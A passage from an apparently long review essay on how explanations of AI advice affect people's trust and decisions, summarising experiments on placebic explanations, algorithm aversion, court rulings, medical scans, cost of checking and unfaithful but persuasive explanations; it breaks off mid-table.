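The learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the learner's own.

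| Transparency | Trust, grade as expected | Trust, disappointing grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Medium | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| High | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system as much as the others did when they saw only the description, but the gap returned when learners also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggested that the extra numbers may have confused people or drawn their attention from the procedure back to the result. The table averages only about 17 learners per cell, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap closed at medium transparency partly because learners who received the expected grade trusted the system less than those at low transparency did.

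The description gave learners some good reason to trust the system, since earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades more accurate. But it was worded the same whether a learner's grade was right or wrong. Only the original grades could have helped a learner notice a mistake in her own grade, and the learners who saw them trusted the system less.

Kizilcec's result may also explain why transparency has mixed effects in other studies. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) found that transparency made an emotion detection system seem more accurate to some users and less accurate to others. Users who get what they expected have little reason to study an explanation, while disappointed users may search it for a justification.

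The outcome of a decision can matter more to people than who made it. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, told 329 participants that either a human lecturer or an AI had allocated their university course topics, although the process was the same in both cases. Participants' perceptions depended on how favourable the allocation was, not on who had supposedly made it. A fair procedure is a good reason to accept a decision, but someone who feels fairly treated still doesn't know whether the decision is correct.

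### Reasons with little or no content

In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let the researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was that the researcher had "to make copies", which everyone at a copier has to do.

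In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended salad for lunch, although she disliked it. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request to enter her weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten read that the algorithm used her details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw a measure of its certainty for each recommendation.

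| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after the empty explanations than after the real ones. None of this trust could have been warranted, because the researchers had written the recommendations in advance, without an algorithm.

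Groups of ten are very small, and the supposedly empty explanations had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is poor, but some participants mentioned the claim when they explained their choices, so it may have led some of them to choose salad. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, also found that bad explanations do not always persuade people. Their participants guessed whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest and tended to go with their own intuition. Fewer of them followed the AI when it came with plausible but unfaithful explanations. People may be easier to reassure when they have no opinion of their own.

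Language models often give reasons without being asked. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) selected 200 requests for which an explanation might be useful and found that about 64% of GPT-4's answers included one. To study how such explanations affect users, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read models' answers and estimate the chance that each was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now long outdated. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users do not normally see.

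People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. The researchers then rewrote the explanations in three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no better. Koch (2026) points out in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this and related research, that length also did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

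The overestimation may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and people used to easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, which gave people no information about accuracy.

When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with less certain wording for less confident answers, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trust based on such wording is at least partly warranted, because the wording changes with the reliability of the answer. Koch also cites evidence that explanations help people decide when to hand a task to an AI if the explanations show where its reasoning differs from their own.

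### Trust based on the system's record

Users can ignore the explanations and judge a system by how often it is right. In experiments with laypeople, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people observed. A record of accuracy is a good reason to trust a system, but people do not always weigh it sensibly.

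Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In one, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw how accurate the model was on 15 forecasts, a second saw how accurate their own forecasts were, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. The bonus was a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth.

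The model outperformed people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The participants had evidence of how well the model performed, but they gave its errors too much weight and compared it too little with the human forecaster.

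Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The aversion in the earlier studies depended on seeing the algorithm err, so an honest explanation that draws attention to a mistake may drive users away from a system that still performs better than they do. Giving users some control may help, since Dietvorst (2020) reports in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

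### How strong the overall link is

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This relationship is weak by the paper's own scale, although the abstract calls it moderate. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

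The studies' results also varied widely around the average, and chance does not account for about 78% of this variation. Based on the paper's estimate of how much the true correlation varies, it would lie between zero and nearly 0.4 in most settings. Such differences would be expected if explanations raise trust in several ways and sometimes lower it, as in Kizilcec's experiment.

A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. The paper is also inconsistent about its evidence, because it excluded qualitative studies but counts 30 that measured trust by methods such as interviews and observation. It pools warranted and unwarranted trust, so a higher correlation would not necessarily have been better for users.

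### When the decision is wrong

A recent study of court rulings found a larger effect. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes the study, by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third read neither. All the ratings used seven-point scales.

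| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers attributed the increase in trust mainly to people feeling fairly treated. Perceived respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia likewise found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrow the gap.

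If the ruling is right, fewer appeals save the losing side money and distress. If it is wrong, an appeal may be the only way to correct it. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases and ten of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations 60% of people appeal, and with them 50% do, whether or not the ruling is right. The explanations then prevent nine pointless appeals and leave one more wrong ruling in place. Now suppose that better explanations help people recognise mistakes, so that nine of the ten wronged people appeal and only 27 of the other 90 do. Appeals fall from 60 to 36, yet courts get the chance to correct three more wrong rulings than they had without explanations. (These numbers are invented.)

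The reported results cannot distinguish these cases because they do not compare right rulings with wrong ones, so a drop in the average intention to appeal is not a benefit in itself. The importance of respect is concerning because a court can explain a wrong ruling as respectfully as a right one.

AI-assisted rulings may well be wrong in ways the loser can't easily see. Scottish Legal News (2026) reported in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major AI model researchers tested. If a model wrongly sides with the better lawyer, an explanation that repeats that lawyer's arguments could also convince the loser that the ruling was right.

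It is also unclear whether real litigants would react as the participants did. The participants had nothing to lose, so by the definition that Jacovi and colleagues use, the study did not measure trust. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK had affected the people whose cases they handled.

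Explanations can also be written to help people challenge a decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need justifications, which help them judge whether an outcome is acceptable and choose the right way to contest it. A court's justification might name the facts and the rule behind the ruling, so that a litigant could spot a wrong date or a missing document. A court could test such explanations by inserting known errors into some sample rulings and comparing how many readers would appeal the flawed rulings with how many would appeal the sound ones.

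## Whether users make better decisions when advice is explained

People may trust advice more when it is explained and still make bad decisions. In the first large experiments to compare decisions with and without explanations, explanations improved decisions little or not at all. In some newer experiments, they clearly helped, mainly where they seem to have made the advice easier to check.

### A transparent model whose mistakes were harder to notice

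*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments. One group worked alone, and four groups had help from a model that used either two or eight of the apartment's features. Two of these four groups saw the model's formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom, while the other two saw only its predictions. Every version of the model predicted the same prices for all but one apartment, so differences between these four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

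The model was a weighted sum rather than a deep network, but this makes the test useful, because people who saw the formula had a completely faithful explanation they could follow with a calculator.

Participants saw ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the number of bathrooms per bedroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who had seen the formula stayed closer to this mistaken price than people who had not. On the ordinary apartments, people with the transparent two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, participants would have done better to adopt the model's predictions unchanged. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled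 down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

The last two experiments suggest that the formula gave people so many numbers to look at that they overlooked an apartment's odd layout. In the third, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people read a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared.

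### Explanations that made people accept wrong advice too

Many studies had reported that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI alone did better in these studies than people with its help. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with explained advice, but the AI was right 87.0% of the time. An explanation can produce such a gain by persuading people to copy the AI.

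Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the AI was right 65% of the time. The study had 1,626 participants, about 100 in each group. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME chose words to highlight, and for the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote a short argument.

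For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. In all three tasks, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve accuracy further. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, raising both *p* and *w* in the team accuracy formula given earlier.

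The researchers also tried "adaptive" explanations, which added the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the uncertain answers, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. They may have known to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw the highlighted words did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes in this set were on reviews that people found easy.

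Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed these data and found that, on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice were less accurate than people working alone. People with advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible if they had always known whether to follow the AI or themselves. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the advantage of people and AI together over the better of the two held for the reviews but not for the LSAT, where the experiment had used only 20 questions.

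A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same review found combinations more likely to succeed when people are better than the AI at the task, or when the AI does only part of it.

### Opposite results from two kinds of task

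Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on tasks involving shapes and tasks involving words. In the first experiment, 27 students solved RAVEN puzzles, which require working out the rules behind a grid of shapes and picking the missing panel from eight options. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote some of the explanations. Others were heatmaps showing where blacking out part of the image most changed the output of a network trained on such puzzles.

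| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate, but only the explanation raised their confidence, and it did not improve their accuracy. The explanation's effect on accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right, though the experiment was small and could have missed a modest difference.

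In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups tried ten hard puzzles, of which the AI solved six. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, with no significant difference between seeing the answer alone and also seeing an explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, but the differences among the groups in these cases fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

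The third experiment used ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of which were correct. Each of the four groups had 20 students. In the table, "Corrected" is the share of wrong AI answers for which students chose the right answer instead.

| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
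| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw ChatGPT's own explanations scored higher than the 60% that the model scored alone. They were 24 percentage points more accurate than students who saw only its answers. About 16 of these points came from the 60% of questions that the model got right, where they accepted its answer 26.7 points more often. The other 8 came from the 40% that it got wrong, where they corrected it 20 points more often. They still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

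This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these experiments, but it comes from only ten questions, which the researchers picked for their difficulty and the model's score on them. The LSAT result of Bansal and colleagues did not generalise beyond its 20 questions, so this one may not either. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one may be a copying mistake. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so nobody knows how the students would have done alone.

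### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offered an account of overreliance that may explain why the two tasks differed. They proposed that people who accept advice unchecked are often making a reasonable trade-off, because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. On this account, an explanation helps if it makes spotting an error easier than solving the task from scratch.

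A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that the advice is right with probability *a*, a right answer is worth *v* to the user, and a check finds and corrects an error with probability *d*. Checking is worth its cost *c* if:

(1 − *a*) · *d* · *v* > *c*

If the advice is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns a dollar and a check corrects half of the errors, then checking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $1, or 10 cents. A user who would have to solve the whole task again, at an effort she values at 15 cents, does better to accept the advice. If an explanation lets her check it for 5 cents' worth of effort, she does better to check. (These numbers are invented.)

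An explanation can also discourage checking or make it less effective. If it makes the AI seem more reliable than it is, the user underestimates the error rate, 1 − *a*, and stops looking for errors. If it makes a wrong answer sound convincing, it lowers *d*, the chance that a check catches the error.

The account fits most of the results so far. A written argument about an LSAT question uses the same words as the question, so a reader can compare each step with the text. A reader checking a written explanation of a RAVEN puzzle has to turn the words back into shapes and test the rule on the grid, which is much of the work of solving the puzzle. Highlighted words in a beer review save little time, because people needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review and must still read the rest to know whether the highlights are misleading.

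Arguments about LSAT questions helped in Cohen and colleagues' experiment but not in the earlier one, for reasons that are less obvious. The earlier explanations were at most two sentences long, which left little to check. One of the researchers had also written arguments for the wrong answers in the same style as the explanations of right answers. These expert explanations again did less well than ChatGPT's when Cohen and colleagues reused them. A model's own argument for a wrong answer may contain a visible gap that a skilled writer would have hidden.

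The difference between the results for shapes and words may have other explanations, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The two tasks used different models, and the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities also differed. ChatGPT often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so users could not rely on its probabilities to spot errors.

### Answering before seeing the advice

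A designer can require users to think before they see the advice, instead of making the advice easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such measures, and Jain and colleagues cite their work as evidence that asking people for a first decision can reduce overreliance. The apartment experiments also suggest this, since people who had already estimated the prices were better at correcting the transparent model's mistakes.

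Users who are confident in the answer they gave before seeing an AI's advice are more likely to keep it, which protects them from wrong advice but also leads them to reject correct advice. In the three-stage RAVEN experiment, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 35.9% of the time when they were most confident.

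*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players working with 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at two tournaments. For some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two systems, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed a chance to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one of the systems repeated the team's own mistake, teams failed to adopt a right answer in 64.5% of cases, because they had already committed to an answer and took the system's agreement as confirmation.

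### Confidence and past performance

The simplest alternative to an explanation is to tell users how likely the advice is to be right. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this in *Beyond Predictions*. Their 272 participants used facts such as age, job and education to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI's advice was correct for 80% of them.

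One group saw the AI's record on similar cases. To group similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether the AI would be right. Each branch ended in a group of similar people, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about that group. A participant might read that the AI was right 80% of the time overall and 82.5% of the time for people like this one.

| Information about the AI | Accuracy |
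|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Its answer only | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer and its record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Overall accuracy was of little use because users cannot tell from it which advice to doubt.

Behzad and colleagues also tested the effect of misleading information. They chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with low confidence and a poor record on similar cases, and the other half came with high confidence and a good record. When confidence was low and the record was poor, showing participants the AI's confidence lowered their odds of following the wrong advice by 39% compared with showing only the answer, and showing the record lowered them by 45%. When confidence was high and the record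 was good, the odds of following the wrong advice were 2.8 times as high with confidence shown as with only the answer, and 1.9 times as high with the record shown.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which has several of the same authors and apparently draws on the same experiment, recommends that designers of medical AI show users the AI's record on similar cases. Its abstract calls this information especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The earlier figures support a weaker claim. The record still misled people in those cases, perhaps less than stated confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, not doctors treating patients.

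How useful a confidence score is depends on how accurate it is. When players and the AI disagreed at the trivia tournaments, using the AI's stated confidence to decide which answer to pick would have worked about as well as choosing between their answers at random.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

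The researchers then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output would help people with these difficult sentences, showing different combinations to ten groups. With no help, people were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong. With search results and quotations alone, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. Only the first increase was statistically significant, so the quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

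Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than with no help. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also caused overreliance. Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", which neither misled nor helped them.

Quotations make checking easier because the user does not have to search for sources herself. They can also help when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The user judges the sentence from the quotations and may never see the AI's verdict, so the quotations need not faithfully explain that verdict. When people with quotations judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the others, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

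In a later round, after people in the same pool had gained practice, quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. A method that suits beginners may therefore need to change as they learn.

The trivia tournaments offer some support for evidence of this kind. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This result is weaker than one from a randomized experiment, because the AI systems wrote their own explanations, and the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways. Players also gave weight to the mere presence of quotations, though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

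In conversation, users can also check advice by asking about the step they doubt. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 667 people answered questions about mathematics, physics and morals, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. Accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. People also improved on questions the model could not solve alone, unlike participants who received fixed advice about reviews and LSAT questions.

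### Doctors and medical scans

Experiments with clinicians have also given mixed results. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 brain scans. They worked without AI, with an AI's answer, and with an answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans.

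When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI, but correct advice would probably have improved diagnoses without the annotations too. Testing the effect of the annotations requires comparing annotated with plain advice, and the only such result Yesil reports is that clinicians rated the annotated advice as slightly more useful. Clinicians were also 1.8 seconds faster with correct, annotated advice than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

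The trial's main finding was that rejecting right advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, apparently an earlier account of the same trial, states this in its title. The finding depends partly on how often the AI was right. With 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a clinician who rejects a tenth of the right advice makes four mistakes, while one who accepts a tenth of the wrong advice makes one. If the AI were less accurate, accepting wrong advice at the same rate would cause a larger share of the mistakes.

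Other clinicians performed best, and resisted wrong advice more, when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Seeing explanations before forming their own view made them rely on the AI more. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes this research, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

The form of the explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from a language model in several formats. HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors routinely use such lists. The cost-of-checking account would predict this if a radiologist can compare each step with the scan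 but has to assess every diagnosis on a list herself.

### How a more capable AI can make its user less accurate

Better advice does not always lead to better decisions, even if users trust it as much as before. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how this can happen when the user and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a shadow on a scan, and the AI then reports the disease because of the same shadow. The AI's agreement adds no new evidence, but if she treats it as an independent opinion, she counts the shadow twice.

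In the model, the user and the AI each have some clues, and each clue points unreliably towards the right answer. The model uses four quantities:

- τ_H and τ_A are the amounts of evidence that the user and the AI have, in proportion to their numbers of clues.
- λ is the share of the AI's clues that the user already has.
- β is the weight that the user gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight.

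A user who ignores the overlap adds the AI's evidence to her own. Her chance of being right is then Φ(*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and:

*r* = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A))

The last term under the root is the penalty for counting evidence twice. Take a user with ten clues who is right 76.0% of the time alone (τ_H = 1). She gives the AI full weight, and all of its clues are among her own (λ = 1). The formula gives these results:

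| Clues the AI has | AI alone | User with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 58.8% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Giving the AI three clues instead of one makes it more accurate but makes its user less accurate, because she now counts three of her ten clues twice and the other seven once. If the AI has all ten, she counts every clue twice, so the clues are again weighted correctly relative to one another.

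The harm in this example is small, and it arises only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2 and the AI is weaker than the user. A user who gives the AI full weight is therefore harmed only if she already has more than half of its clues. Giving the AI less weight protects her from counting evidence twice, but it wastes good advice from a strong AI. The best level of trust thus depends on how capable the AI is and how much of its evidence is new to her.

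Kong and colleagues tested the model on part of the ChatBench data and did not find this harm. AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. They estimated the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and participants gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. At that weight, harm would require an overlap of about 86%. Trusting GPT-4o too little was the bigger mistake. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time and its users 85.1%, and a simulated rule that followed GPT-4o more often raised the users' accuracy to 87.7%.

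Riedl and Weidmann concluded instead from the same experiment that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, whose score they put at 71%. Kong and colleagues had kept only the conversations in which the model recommended a definite answer, which probably favoured the model. Whether users added anything to GPT-4o therefore depends on which conversations one counts.

The model treats advice the same whether or not it is explained, but an explanation could change how users deal with the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If a heatmap highlights the shadow, the doctor might realize that the AI relied only on evidence she had already seen, and give its agreement less weight. She might instead take the heatmap as independent confirmation and become more confident in a mistake.

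## When the explanation that wins trust is not the faithful one

A hospital that buys a diagnostic network can usually choose among several ways of explaining the same output. If it picks the one that doctors like or believe most, it selects for plausibility, which does no harm as long as the most convincing explanation is also the most faithful. But a faithful explanation of a faulty network shows the fault, and people who see it trust the network less.

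Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia in a healthy patient because the X-ray carries the tag of a portable scanner, which staff use mostly for very sick people. Three heatmaps meant to explain the diagnosis highlight the same number of pixels in different places. Their faithfulness is scored by comprehensiveness, which here is how much deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the network's probability of pneumonia from 0.91.

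| What the heatmap highlights | Probability after deletion | Faithfulness | Doctors who accept the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag | 0.12 | 0.79 | 15% |
| Half the tag and part of a faint shadow in the lung | 0.52 | 0.39 | 55% |
| The shadow | 0.87 | 0.04 | 80% |

A developer would learn most from the heatmap of the tag, which doctors would reject first. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the next paragraph.)

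The hospital would probably compare methods over many patients. Suppose the network wrongly relies on the tag for 10 patients in 100 and correctly relies on signs of disease in the lungs for the other 90. With a faithful method, doctors accept 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 15% = 73.5% of the diagnoses. With a method that always highlights the lungs, they accept 80%. The unfaithful method has the higher acceptance rate, although it differs from the faithful one only for the ten patients with a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that counted acceptance of right and wrong diagnoses separately would choose the faithful method, but it would first have to find out which diagnoses were wrong.

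In *HIVE* (2021), a test of methods for explaining image networks, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the network as closely as its form, such as a decision tree, allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that closeness to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts simplification as persuasive too, so the word does not imply deceit. Jacovi and Goldberg treat persuasiveness in this sense as another name for plausibility.

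Herman worried that testing explanations on people would push the research field towards persuasion. Researchers publish the methods that score best with people, and others copy those methods. They may not notice that the scores came partly from matching what people already expected.

One of Herman's remedies was to make the compromise explicit. Let *f* be the network's output for some input, *g* the output that the explanation implies, and *u* the output that the user expects. The explanation method normally minimises (*f* − *g*)². Herman suggested adding a term *C*(*u* − *g*)², where *C* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. For a single input, the best value is then:

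*g* = (*f* + *Cu*) / (1 + *C*)

If the network gives a defendant a 90% risk of reoffending, the user expects 30% and *C* is 0.5, the explanation describes a network that would have given 70%. With *C* at 1, it would be 60%. A more stubborn user therefore gets an explanation that is less faithful to the real network. A developer can see *C* and set it to zero, but a company that keeps whichever explanation users rate highest makes the same compromise without anyone choosing its size.

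### Concise and complete explanations

Some loss of detail is unavoidable. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate a system's behaviour in more situations. A list of every parameter and operation would be complete but far too long to read, since ResNet, a common image network, performs about 10 billion operations on each image. Psychologists have also found that people prefer explanations with one cause, even when an explanation with several causes is more probable.

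Gilpin and colleagues argued that it is unethical to simplify an explanation to raise trust if users cannot understand what the simplification leaves out. They considered it worse to design the explanation to hide undesirable features of the system.

This settles the easy cases. A bank that deletes race from a list of reasons is deceiving its customers. It is harder to judge a bank that shows every applicant the three largest reasons and never looks at what this leaves out. Suppose that an applicant needs 600 points for a loan and gets 593. The bank tells her that she lost 45 points for missed payments, 30 for a low income and 20 for a short credit history. It does not tell her that she lost another 12 for her postcode. Without that deduction she would have had 605 points and received the loan. (These numbers are invented.)

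The bank did not adopt its rule to hide the postcode, and the omission would make no difference to an applicant with 520 points. But this applicant was refused the loan because of the postcode deduction, which may be a stand-in for ethnicity, and she has lost the chance to challenge it. Good intentions therefore do not make a simplification honest. A better test is whether the missing detail would change what the reader does. The bank could check this by showing the full list to a sample of applicants and counting how many then want to appeal. By this test, the same short list can be honest for one applicant and misleading for another, and it would mislead any regulator checking for discrimination.

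### A biased model that people trusted

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) measured how much such omissions affect trust. The study asked 47 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted a model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

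The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored both records the students wanted. It predicted with 83% accuracy which defendants would flee or commit another crime. Because the model consisted of readable rules, the researchers could show some students the model itself and others an approximate explanation of it. Each of the 41 students in this part of the study saw one version, with about ten students per version, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

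| What students saw | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who trusted the model |
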